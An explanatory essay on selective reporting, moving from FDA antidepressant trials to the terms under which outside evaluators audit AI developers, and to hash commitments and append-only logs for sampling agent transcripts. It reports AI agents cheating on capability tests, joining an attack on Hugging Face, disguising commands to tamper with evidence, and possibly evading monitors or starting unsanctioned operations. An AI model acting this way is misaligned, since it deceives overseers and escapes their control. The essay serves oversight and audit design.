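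A drug company seeking approval to sell an antidepressant in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will measure success, then report the results by that measure and hand over the raw data. Doctors mostly read about trials in medical journals, which had no such rules. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with what journals published about them. The trials included 12,564 patients and tested 12 drugs that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004.

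| The FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 percent, appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51 percent of trials were positive. All 11 trials in the fourth column had failed on the main outcome the company specified in advance, and the articles highlighted a different, favourable result. Nine of the articles left out the original main outcome.

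This made the drugs look better than they were, although they still beat placebo on average. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit in standard deviations and got 0.41 from the journals and 0.31 from the FDA's files. Using the FDA's data for only the published trials gives an average of 0.37. So leaving trials out accounts for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and the way the articles presented the remaining trials accounts for roughly 0.04.

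The researchers could do this only because they had access to a second, more complete record. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, which extends the comparison to 105 trials, notes that without the FDA reviews nobody could have concluded that ten of the trials published as positive were not positive.

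The FDA's files could not show who was responsible for trials going unpublished. Turner and colleagues write that companies and researchers may have failed to submit articles, journals may have rejected them, or both. Eli Lilly, which makes Prozac, objected that Turner and colleagues had not counted articles that combined two or more trials. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Lilly lashes out at clinical data suppression suggestion* (2008), the company also said it had presented the studies in question at medical congresses and that the public could read them on its website from 2004.

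Lilly had a point about the counting. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* looked at the same 74 trials and found that 32 had no article of their own, but 23 of these appeared in articles combining several trials, leaving nine completely unpublished. The combined articles were still little help to readers who wanted to know whether a drug worked, because a company can publish a trial many times without telling readers that it failed. Just 5 percent of the combined articles reached a negative conclusion, always about safety, and they gave individual results on the original question for only 22 percent of the trials that had appeared nowhere else. One trial of duloxetine, a Lilly drug, featured in 44 publications.

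The industry's other defence was that things had changed. A representative of the US drug makers' association, quoted in Eliot Shapleigh's *antidepressant studies unpublished*, a reposted news report, pointed out that all the data came from before 2004. Later evidence partly supports this defence. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 15 trials that were not positive, journals reported seven accurately, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (For the older drugs, the follow-up counts four accurate reports out of 37, while the original article counts three out of 36.) The inflation in the drugs' apparent benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. But six of the 15 trials were still unpublished, and two appeared only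 in a combined article with a positive result.

### Did advance registration make the difference?

Between the two groups of antidepressants, outsiders gained a way to learn that a trial existed. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a US law required registration for many trials in 2007. A researcher who registers a trial publicly states its main outcome and cannot later replace it with a more favorable one without leaving evidence.

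*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence that this matters. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

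This pattern doesn't prove that researchers used to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, or that registration stopped them. None of the earlier trials had registered in advance and all of the later ones had, so the sample can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin rule out some alternative explanations. About 60 percent of trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Unpublished trials are also an unlikely explanation, since nearly all trials of this size get published. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI became more involved in designing and running trials, and journals tightened their reporting standards in other ways. Kaplan and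 Irvin say that their study cannot establish a cause.

The dates in their tables give another reason for caution. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened. Researchers registered these trials before publishing, but after the work had started, in some cases years after. Registration may still have come before anyone saw the results. If it didn't, researchers could have used the results to choose which outcome to register.

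Among the 25 registered trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome, a finding that does not depend on comparing two periods. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, close to half of the trials could have claimed success, not far from the 57 percent of the earlier period. Nobody can say how many would have. But Turner and colleagues showed that this does happen in articles on antidepressants, by comparing what a company had promised to measure in each trial with what it published. That comparison is better evidence than any change in the overall success rate.

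### How many of AI developers' claims can outsiders check?

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files on antidepressants, so outsiders usually have to start from what developers publish. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of AI models, taken from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It assessed whether a reader could verify each claim using only the information released with it, and scored the claims on six criteria for reproducibility. Only 21 percent (about 13) were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test, or outsiders lacked access to what they needed to repeat it.

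The other 48 or so claims may well be true. A developer can fail Chaudhury's criteria by writing carelessly, or by withholding test questions so that future models cannot train on them. He describes the audit as a proof of concept and uses his own scoring system. Sixteen documents are also too few to rank developers or give a precise figure for the industry. Still, the audit shows that readers had to take the developer's word for most of these claims.

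The 21 percent figure also does not measure completeness, because a claim can meet Chaudhury's criteria even if the developer left out tests on which the model did badly.

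## What do AI developers let outside evaluators see and publish?

Chaudhury worked only from public documents. Some outside evaluators see much more, under agreements they negotiate separately with each developer. These agreements have no common framework, so their terms vary widely. Charnock and colleagues note that even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Until the summer of 2026, developers mostly sent models and written answers to evaluators who worked elsewhere. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company for a sustained period with some of the access its staff have.

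### Testing a model from outside

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and investigates incidents. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. It also updated some of its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication.

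METR explains in a footnote that it and OpenAI both understood this review as a check for confidential material, not a chance to reject conclusions about safety. METR changed no conclusions because of the review, and it thinks such checks are reasonable. But the understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

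METR also ended up relying partly on evidence that OpenAI had picked. OpenAI describes its outside assessments as "open-ended testing" in which teams apply their own methods, and METR did choose its own tests, but they gave no clear answer. METR tried to measure how long a task Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. Sol cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating: about 11 hours if it counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

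OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which its monitoring caught misbehaviour during internal use. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports fairly obvious misbehaviour would probably catch worse. The inference would be weaker if OpenAI had left out incidents that it discovered late or by luck, and METR had no way to know whether it had. METR wrote that an evaluation of this kind cannot show whether models are learning to evade the company's monitors, because finding that out takes deep access to internal systems.

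Anthropic had been using a different arrangement, in which METR reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. For a 2025 report on sabotage, METR (2025) received unredacted copies of the report and of a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also received written answers and interviewed key employees. For a report from February 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator who has read the removed passages can tell the public whether they matter. But Anthropic had chosen the questions and evidence in the argument that METR was checking. These reviews continue alongside the newer agreements, and METR published two more, on sections of Anthropic's August report, in October and November.

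### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered companies instead of individual models. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them very hard to shut down.

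Looking at whole companies makes it harder to miss a risky internal tool, but a company could still have left out an even stronger model.

METR had more control over the text than it would have a month later with Sol. It first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public facts it could release. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

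However, any company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. A developer could therefore read its private report, dislike it and withdraw unnoticed. Readers can see that four developers stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether any others started, so a developer can safely withhold a bad report, as in Dye's model.

The option to leave can also influence the report when nobody uses it. METR says that it depends on good relationships with developers, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some details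 that supported its main claims were removed without readers being told. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can tell only the direction of the bias, not its size.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions about events between June 26 and July 13, dates that OpenAI set. The investigation could establish a good deal about the agents but little about the company, because it did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated the attack and planned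 to prevent another.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. METR received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to an unauthorised message board. METR had planned to spend only two days on site. After it raised questions in its first private report about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, OpenAI invited the team back for two days to clarify them. After METR pointed out in its second report that the material was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

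The extra visits corrected a mistake. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, referred to a phase of some collective project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had done much to organise the others. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they might have published the mistake. OpenAI deserves METR's praise for sharing so much, but METR asked for more because it noticed that something was missing, and OpenAI could have refused.

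The investigators also had far too much to read. If all three had done nothing else for six eight-hour days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each extremely long transcript. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which the report calls "often-unreliable". Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". This added a second layer of selection, because the investigators mostly read what their own agents flagged. The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had at some point disguised which command it was running, though only on a small scale.

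METR and Redwood had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its decisions during drafting and redaction.

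OpenAI gave evaluators less freedom to publish in a second exercise that summer. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and did not let them take the devices it lent them out of the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

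### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

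The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Either would probably reduce leaks, but staff may be less frank with a colleague in the room, and an evaluator who sees only one company is less likely to notice when it withholds something its competitors share. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

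A third person, who knew about earlier dealings between evaluators and developers, told Reuters that what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can be information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property. OpenAI, for example, cited intellectual property when it limited the Hugging Face report's quotations from the agents' reasoning, which was some of the best evidence of why they had joined the attack.

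On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the company had recently become more open in the negotiations.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

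Matching METR's access to an existing team's makes some kinds of concealment harder. If a risk analyst at the next desk can open a folder that METR cannot, METR is likely to learn that the folder exists. To hide a document reliably, Anthropic would have to hide it from its own risk staff too.

Three kinds of material remain off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Each exclusion has an obvious justification but limits what evaluators can check. If the 50 bad transcripts in the running example came from agents working for customers, METR might have to rely on Anthropic's summary of them. A company can sometimes make an incident report privileged by having its lawyers direct the investigation. To judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, an evaluator may need to know something about how the model is built.

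METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says these include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. How much protection this gives depends on how narrowly Anthropic interprets the categories, which cannot be determined from the announcement.

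Most of Anthropic's evaluators will not have these terms. The company is creating three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

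SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. For now, Anthropic could block an unwelcome review of that chapter. Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

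Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, he says, whereas six people at Anthropic will struggle to keep up with the documents and will leave much of the company unexamined. He calls the likely result "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He is probably right about the workload, as the Hugging Face transcripts suggest. But sampling error, unlike curation by Anthropic, need not favour the company, because METR itself chooses what to leave unread when it runs out of time.

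### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said it would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These could include intermediate model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can sample versions of the model from the run, records of its attempts and the monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR therefore picks the 200 transcripts itself,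 from a store that OpenAI chose. Specifying the largest run also makes the choice harder to manipulate than letting OpenAI pick any run, though METR may need OpenAI's help to confirm which run is largest. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on its models' alignment after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is useful because OpenAI's own tests determine much of what outsiders hear about its models. But Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

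Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The work could make the models safer, but it is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The starting date is not yet known, according to The Geek's Russian account of the announcement, *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

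The third claim covers everything the models have done inside the company, so an incomplete record could make it look true. For the first stage of the project, OpenAI has promised access to "flagged behaviors", among other things. If Apollo later had to judge internal use from flagged behaviour alone, it would miss any attempt the monitors had missed. It would then have to rely on the fourth claim, that OpenAI could have detected the reasoning.

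OpenAI can withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can ask for more names to be added to the list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if someone not on the list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

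Apollo can publish what it learns in an approved conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in May. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

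Readers would then know about the refusal, but not whether the engineer had revealed a serious failure or had been wrong about the dates. If OpenAI considered the logs too sensitive to share, Apollo could not find out either.

Apollo will state the limitations of its two reports, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

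### Comparing the agreements

| Arrangement (2026) | Who sets the scope | Who picks the material | Who picks the interviewees | Who pays | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | METR, with the four developers' cooperation | Each developer | Unclear; developers answered a questionnaire | METR takes no fee | METR, but each developer approves the release of its non-public facts |
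| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR chooses its tests | OpenAI | No interviews listed; OpenAI answered in writing | METR takes no fee | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI sets the dates; seven agreed questions | OpenAI, which added more when METR pointed out gaps | Unclear; OpenAI staff answered questions | METR takes no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits | METR, but OpenAI can remove almost anything non-public |
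| Anthropic and METR, October | METR | METR, outside three closed categories | No approved list reported; Anthropic encourages staff to talk | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies hardware and offices | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November | Four claims set out in advance | OpenAI, which can withhold on three grounds | OpenAI | Unclear | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on staff statements |
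| OpenAI and METR, November | METR, within one training run | METR, within the agreed access | Unclear | METR takes no fee | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

The publication terms in the last column improved between June and November. OpenAI could legally have blocked METR's conclusions about Sol, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Judging by the written evidence, Apollo's publication terms are fairly close to METR's at Anthropic. The two arrangements differ more in what material the evaluators can see and whom they can interview. Anthropic lists what METR cannot see and opens most of the rest, whereas OpenAI selects what Apollo can see. METR can therefore still come across an internal tool that Anthropic forgets about, while Apollo will probably never hear of one that OpenAI forgets.

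### Do OpenAI's terms match its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Several AI safety researchers say that the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. None can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She said that employees help evaluators by telling them what they're missing.

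Slack messages are useful to evaluators because employees write them while working, without an auditor in mind. An engineer may complain in one, for example, that a monitor was off all weekend.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may have a grievance, but he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows the subject well. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement acknowledging that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

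OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said that evaluators have a process for getting statements from it about things they learn informally.

The lack of a standard, which Charnock and colleagues pointed out in January, does not explain why the terms are narrower than OpenAI's own promise. Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier without a standard. A better defence is that this is a first phase, as OpenAI calls it. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad of the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but should also say plainly that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement linked them to the White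 House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

### Who pays, and who picks the evaluator?

An auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. METR avoids this by accepting no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. The same source says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. It could probably have managed without them, because it had recently raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

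METR could not have done this work without OpenAI's permission, because only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models, logs and staff. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access, so it acknowledges that its relationships with them influence what it writes.

It is less clear who pays for the work of Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A company that might one day sell itself to the developer it is assessing has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it, though Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence.

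Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters casts doubt on the evaluators' independence. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of each team, according to Mother Jones. A developer that knows the field could invite the evaluators least likely to find a particular problem, just as it could send the transcripts least likely to contain one. There is little sign that either company has done so, and Mowshowitz, who criticises OpenAI's terms, considers all four of its choices good. But the developers will have read the first reports when they decide whom to invite back.

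## What changes when the auditor samples from records fixed in advance?

METR can choose its own samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it still has to trust that nobody altered the records before it read them. It would need to trust OpenAI less if OpenAI first fixed the records in a way that exposed any later change, and METR then read a random sample. A developer that follows this procedure can't choose the sample or secretly replace a bad record after learning which ones the auditor wants, but it can still leave records out of the set it fixes.

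### Fixing the list before the draw

With the 10,000 transcripts of the running example, the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer lists its transcripts and numbers them from 1 to 10,000.
2. It gives the auditor a commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the whole list that makes any later change detectable. The auditor has not yet seen a single transcript.
3. A source that neither side controls then publishes a random number, which determines the 200 transcripts the auditor will read.
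4. The developer produces those 200, and the auditor checks each one against the commitment.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, changing even one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. If the developer hands over a transcript's hash today and the transcript next month, the auditor can recompute the hash and see whether anyone has edited the text in between.

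A hash hides a file's contents, but outsiders can still use it to test guesses. If a record contains only "incident" or "no incident", anyone can hash both and see which matches. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a design for checking companies that fine-tune models for customers, prevents this by adding a "salt" of 256 random bits to each record before hashing it.

A Merkle tree lets the developer hand over one hash instead of 10,000. The developer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5,000, then repeats the process until a single hash, the root, remains. Editing any transcript changes its own hash and every hash above it, including the root. To check transcript 4,217, the auditor needs only that transcript, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, so the other transcripts stay private. Because the number of hashes halves at each level, a check on 10,000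 records needs about 14 neighbouring hashes, which take up less than half a kilobyte. Proofs can stay small for much larger collections too. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging AI agents' actions at the level of the operating system, cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events.

The developer must commit to its records before it can see which ones the auditor will sample. A random sample of 200 will miss all 50 bad transcripts about 36 percent of the time. If the developer could see the draw before committing, it could reshuffle the list until it got a clean sample, which would take fewer than three attempts on average. To prevent this, *OVIG* (2026), a design for verifying training runs, computes the selection from the commitment and a public random value that appears only after the commitment. This value could come from a randomness beacon, a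 service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule.

A public draw also constrains the auditor. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes an open network whose members run AI models for one another, with a rule that randomly selects jobs to check. Anyone can recompute which jobs the rule selected, so the operator can't secretly choose which members to check. An AI company's auditor could use the same rule to show that it didn't favor a client when choosing what to check.

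### What a random 200 can find

*ReplayAudit* gives the exact formula. If a list has N records, of which k are bad, and the auditor draws s of them, the chance of drawing at least one bad record is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 50 bad transcripts among 10,000, a sample of 200 succeeds about 64 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs about 580.

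That assumes all 50 are on the list. The developer could have left some out before committing, or padded the list with trivial sessions.

| What the developer put on the list | Chance that 200 include a bad transcript | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 transcripts, including all 50 bad ones | 64% | 580 |
| 9,960 transcripts, including 10 of the bad ones | 18% | 2,580 |
| 9,950 transcripts, none of them bad | 0% | No sample is large enough |
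| All 10,000 transcripts plus 90,000 trivial sessions | 10% | 5,800 |

Random sampling stops the developer from choosing which items the auditor checks, but the sample can't include anything missing from the list. According to the PCAOB's standard on sampling, an auditor looking for omitted items has to sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. The next two sections cover comparable sources for AI.

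Padding the records with trivial tasks is easier to deal with, because an auditor could sample long and trivial tasks separately. The PCAOB lets financial auditors sort items into similar groups and sample from each in the same way.

Even with a complete list, a clean sample can leave many bad transcripts undetected. If all 200 sampled transcripts are clean, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 150 of the 10,000 are bad. If only one of the 10,000 shows an agent copying itself to an outside server, the sample has a 2 percent chance of including it. The PCAOB has auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. An auditor of an AI developer might similarly read every transcript that a monitor flagged and sample the rest.

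The auditor also needs a rule for selected transcripts that the developer cannot produce. Samples of 200 often contain exactly one bad transcript, so allowing the developer to replace one file it claims is corrupt cuts the chance of detection from 64 percent to about 26 percent. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor asks whether treating the missing item as misstated would change the conclusion. If it would, the auditor should consider looking for other evidence, and must in any case consider what the failure implies about management's integrity. The commitment also helps by showing that the missing transcript existed.

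### More transcripts or deeper access?

All these figures assume that the auditor recognises a bad transcript when they read it. An auditor who recognises only half of them has about a 40 percent chance of catching one in a sample of 200. Reading more transcripts would help, and seeing what happened inside the model might too.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these resources can replace another. They trained small neural networks as auditors in three tasks, and in each they varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the auditing network was, which stood in for computing power.

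In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. Data and computing power helped much more than access. That makes sense because the answer depends only on the model's outputs, and more queries improve the estimate.

In the second case, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Its score rose by 0.08 on average when it could also see the raw number behind each answer, and rose further when it could see the model's internal layers. A commitment would not have prevented this, because the developer could have committed to the swapped answers.

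The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the models' internals, the auditor scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, it scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and that view, it scored 0.98. But even an auditor with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies it had not trained on.

A developer that refuses access to a model's internals can therefore make up for it with more data only in some cases. The experiments support this only loosely, because the first two tasks used small models built for the purpose and a better auditing method might get more out of the same resources. Still, the experiments suggest that auditors and developers should agree on what the auditor is looking for before they negotiate access.

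### Logs that expose deletions

If the developer draws up its list of records only when the audit begins, it has had months to remove embarrassing transcripts. An append-only log shortens that period. The developer adds each record soon after creating it and sends the log's latest root to outsiders at regular intervals.

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which protects secure connections to websites. A secure website has a certificate, a signed file used to prove its identity. If a certificate issuer makes a mistake or gets hacked, an impostor may obtain a certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they did not request.

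Each log is a growing Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the current root. Suppose a monitor saves Monday's root, which covers 10,000 entries, and by Friday the log has 10,400. The monitor asks for a consistency proof, a short series of hashes from which it can recompute both roots. The operator can supply a valid proof only if Friday's log begins with the same 10,000 entries in the same order, with none deleted or altered. But somebody outside must have kept Monday's root, because otherwise the operator could rebuild the tree without a deleted entry and nobody would know.

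A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, showing the auditor one that omits an incident and a regulator the full version. Each log would grow consistently, so neither the auditor nor the regulator would notice anything wrong by checking alone. They can expose the operator by comparing the roots they received. Two roots for the same number of entries must be identical, and roots for different numbers must have a consistency proof between them. If the roots conflict, the operator's signatures on both prove that it showed them different logs.

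According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording the work of AI agents, Certificate Transparency called for this kind of comparison but left the method to later work. *NovaFabric* instead adopts witness cosigning, in which several independent witnesses must sign each root before anyone accepts it. The operator could then show two versions only by deceiving the witnesses or getting them to collude.

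An AI developer could use such a log without publishing any transcripts. It could send each day's root to METR and to a regulator, and an auditor could later draw a random sample from everything logged up to a given date. To hide a bad transcript, the developer would have to leave it out of the log that same day, before it knew whether anyone would ask about it. That is harder than removing transcripts from a list later, though the developer may notice something as embarrassing as an agent switching off a monitor soon enough to leave it out.

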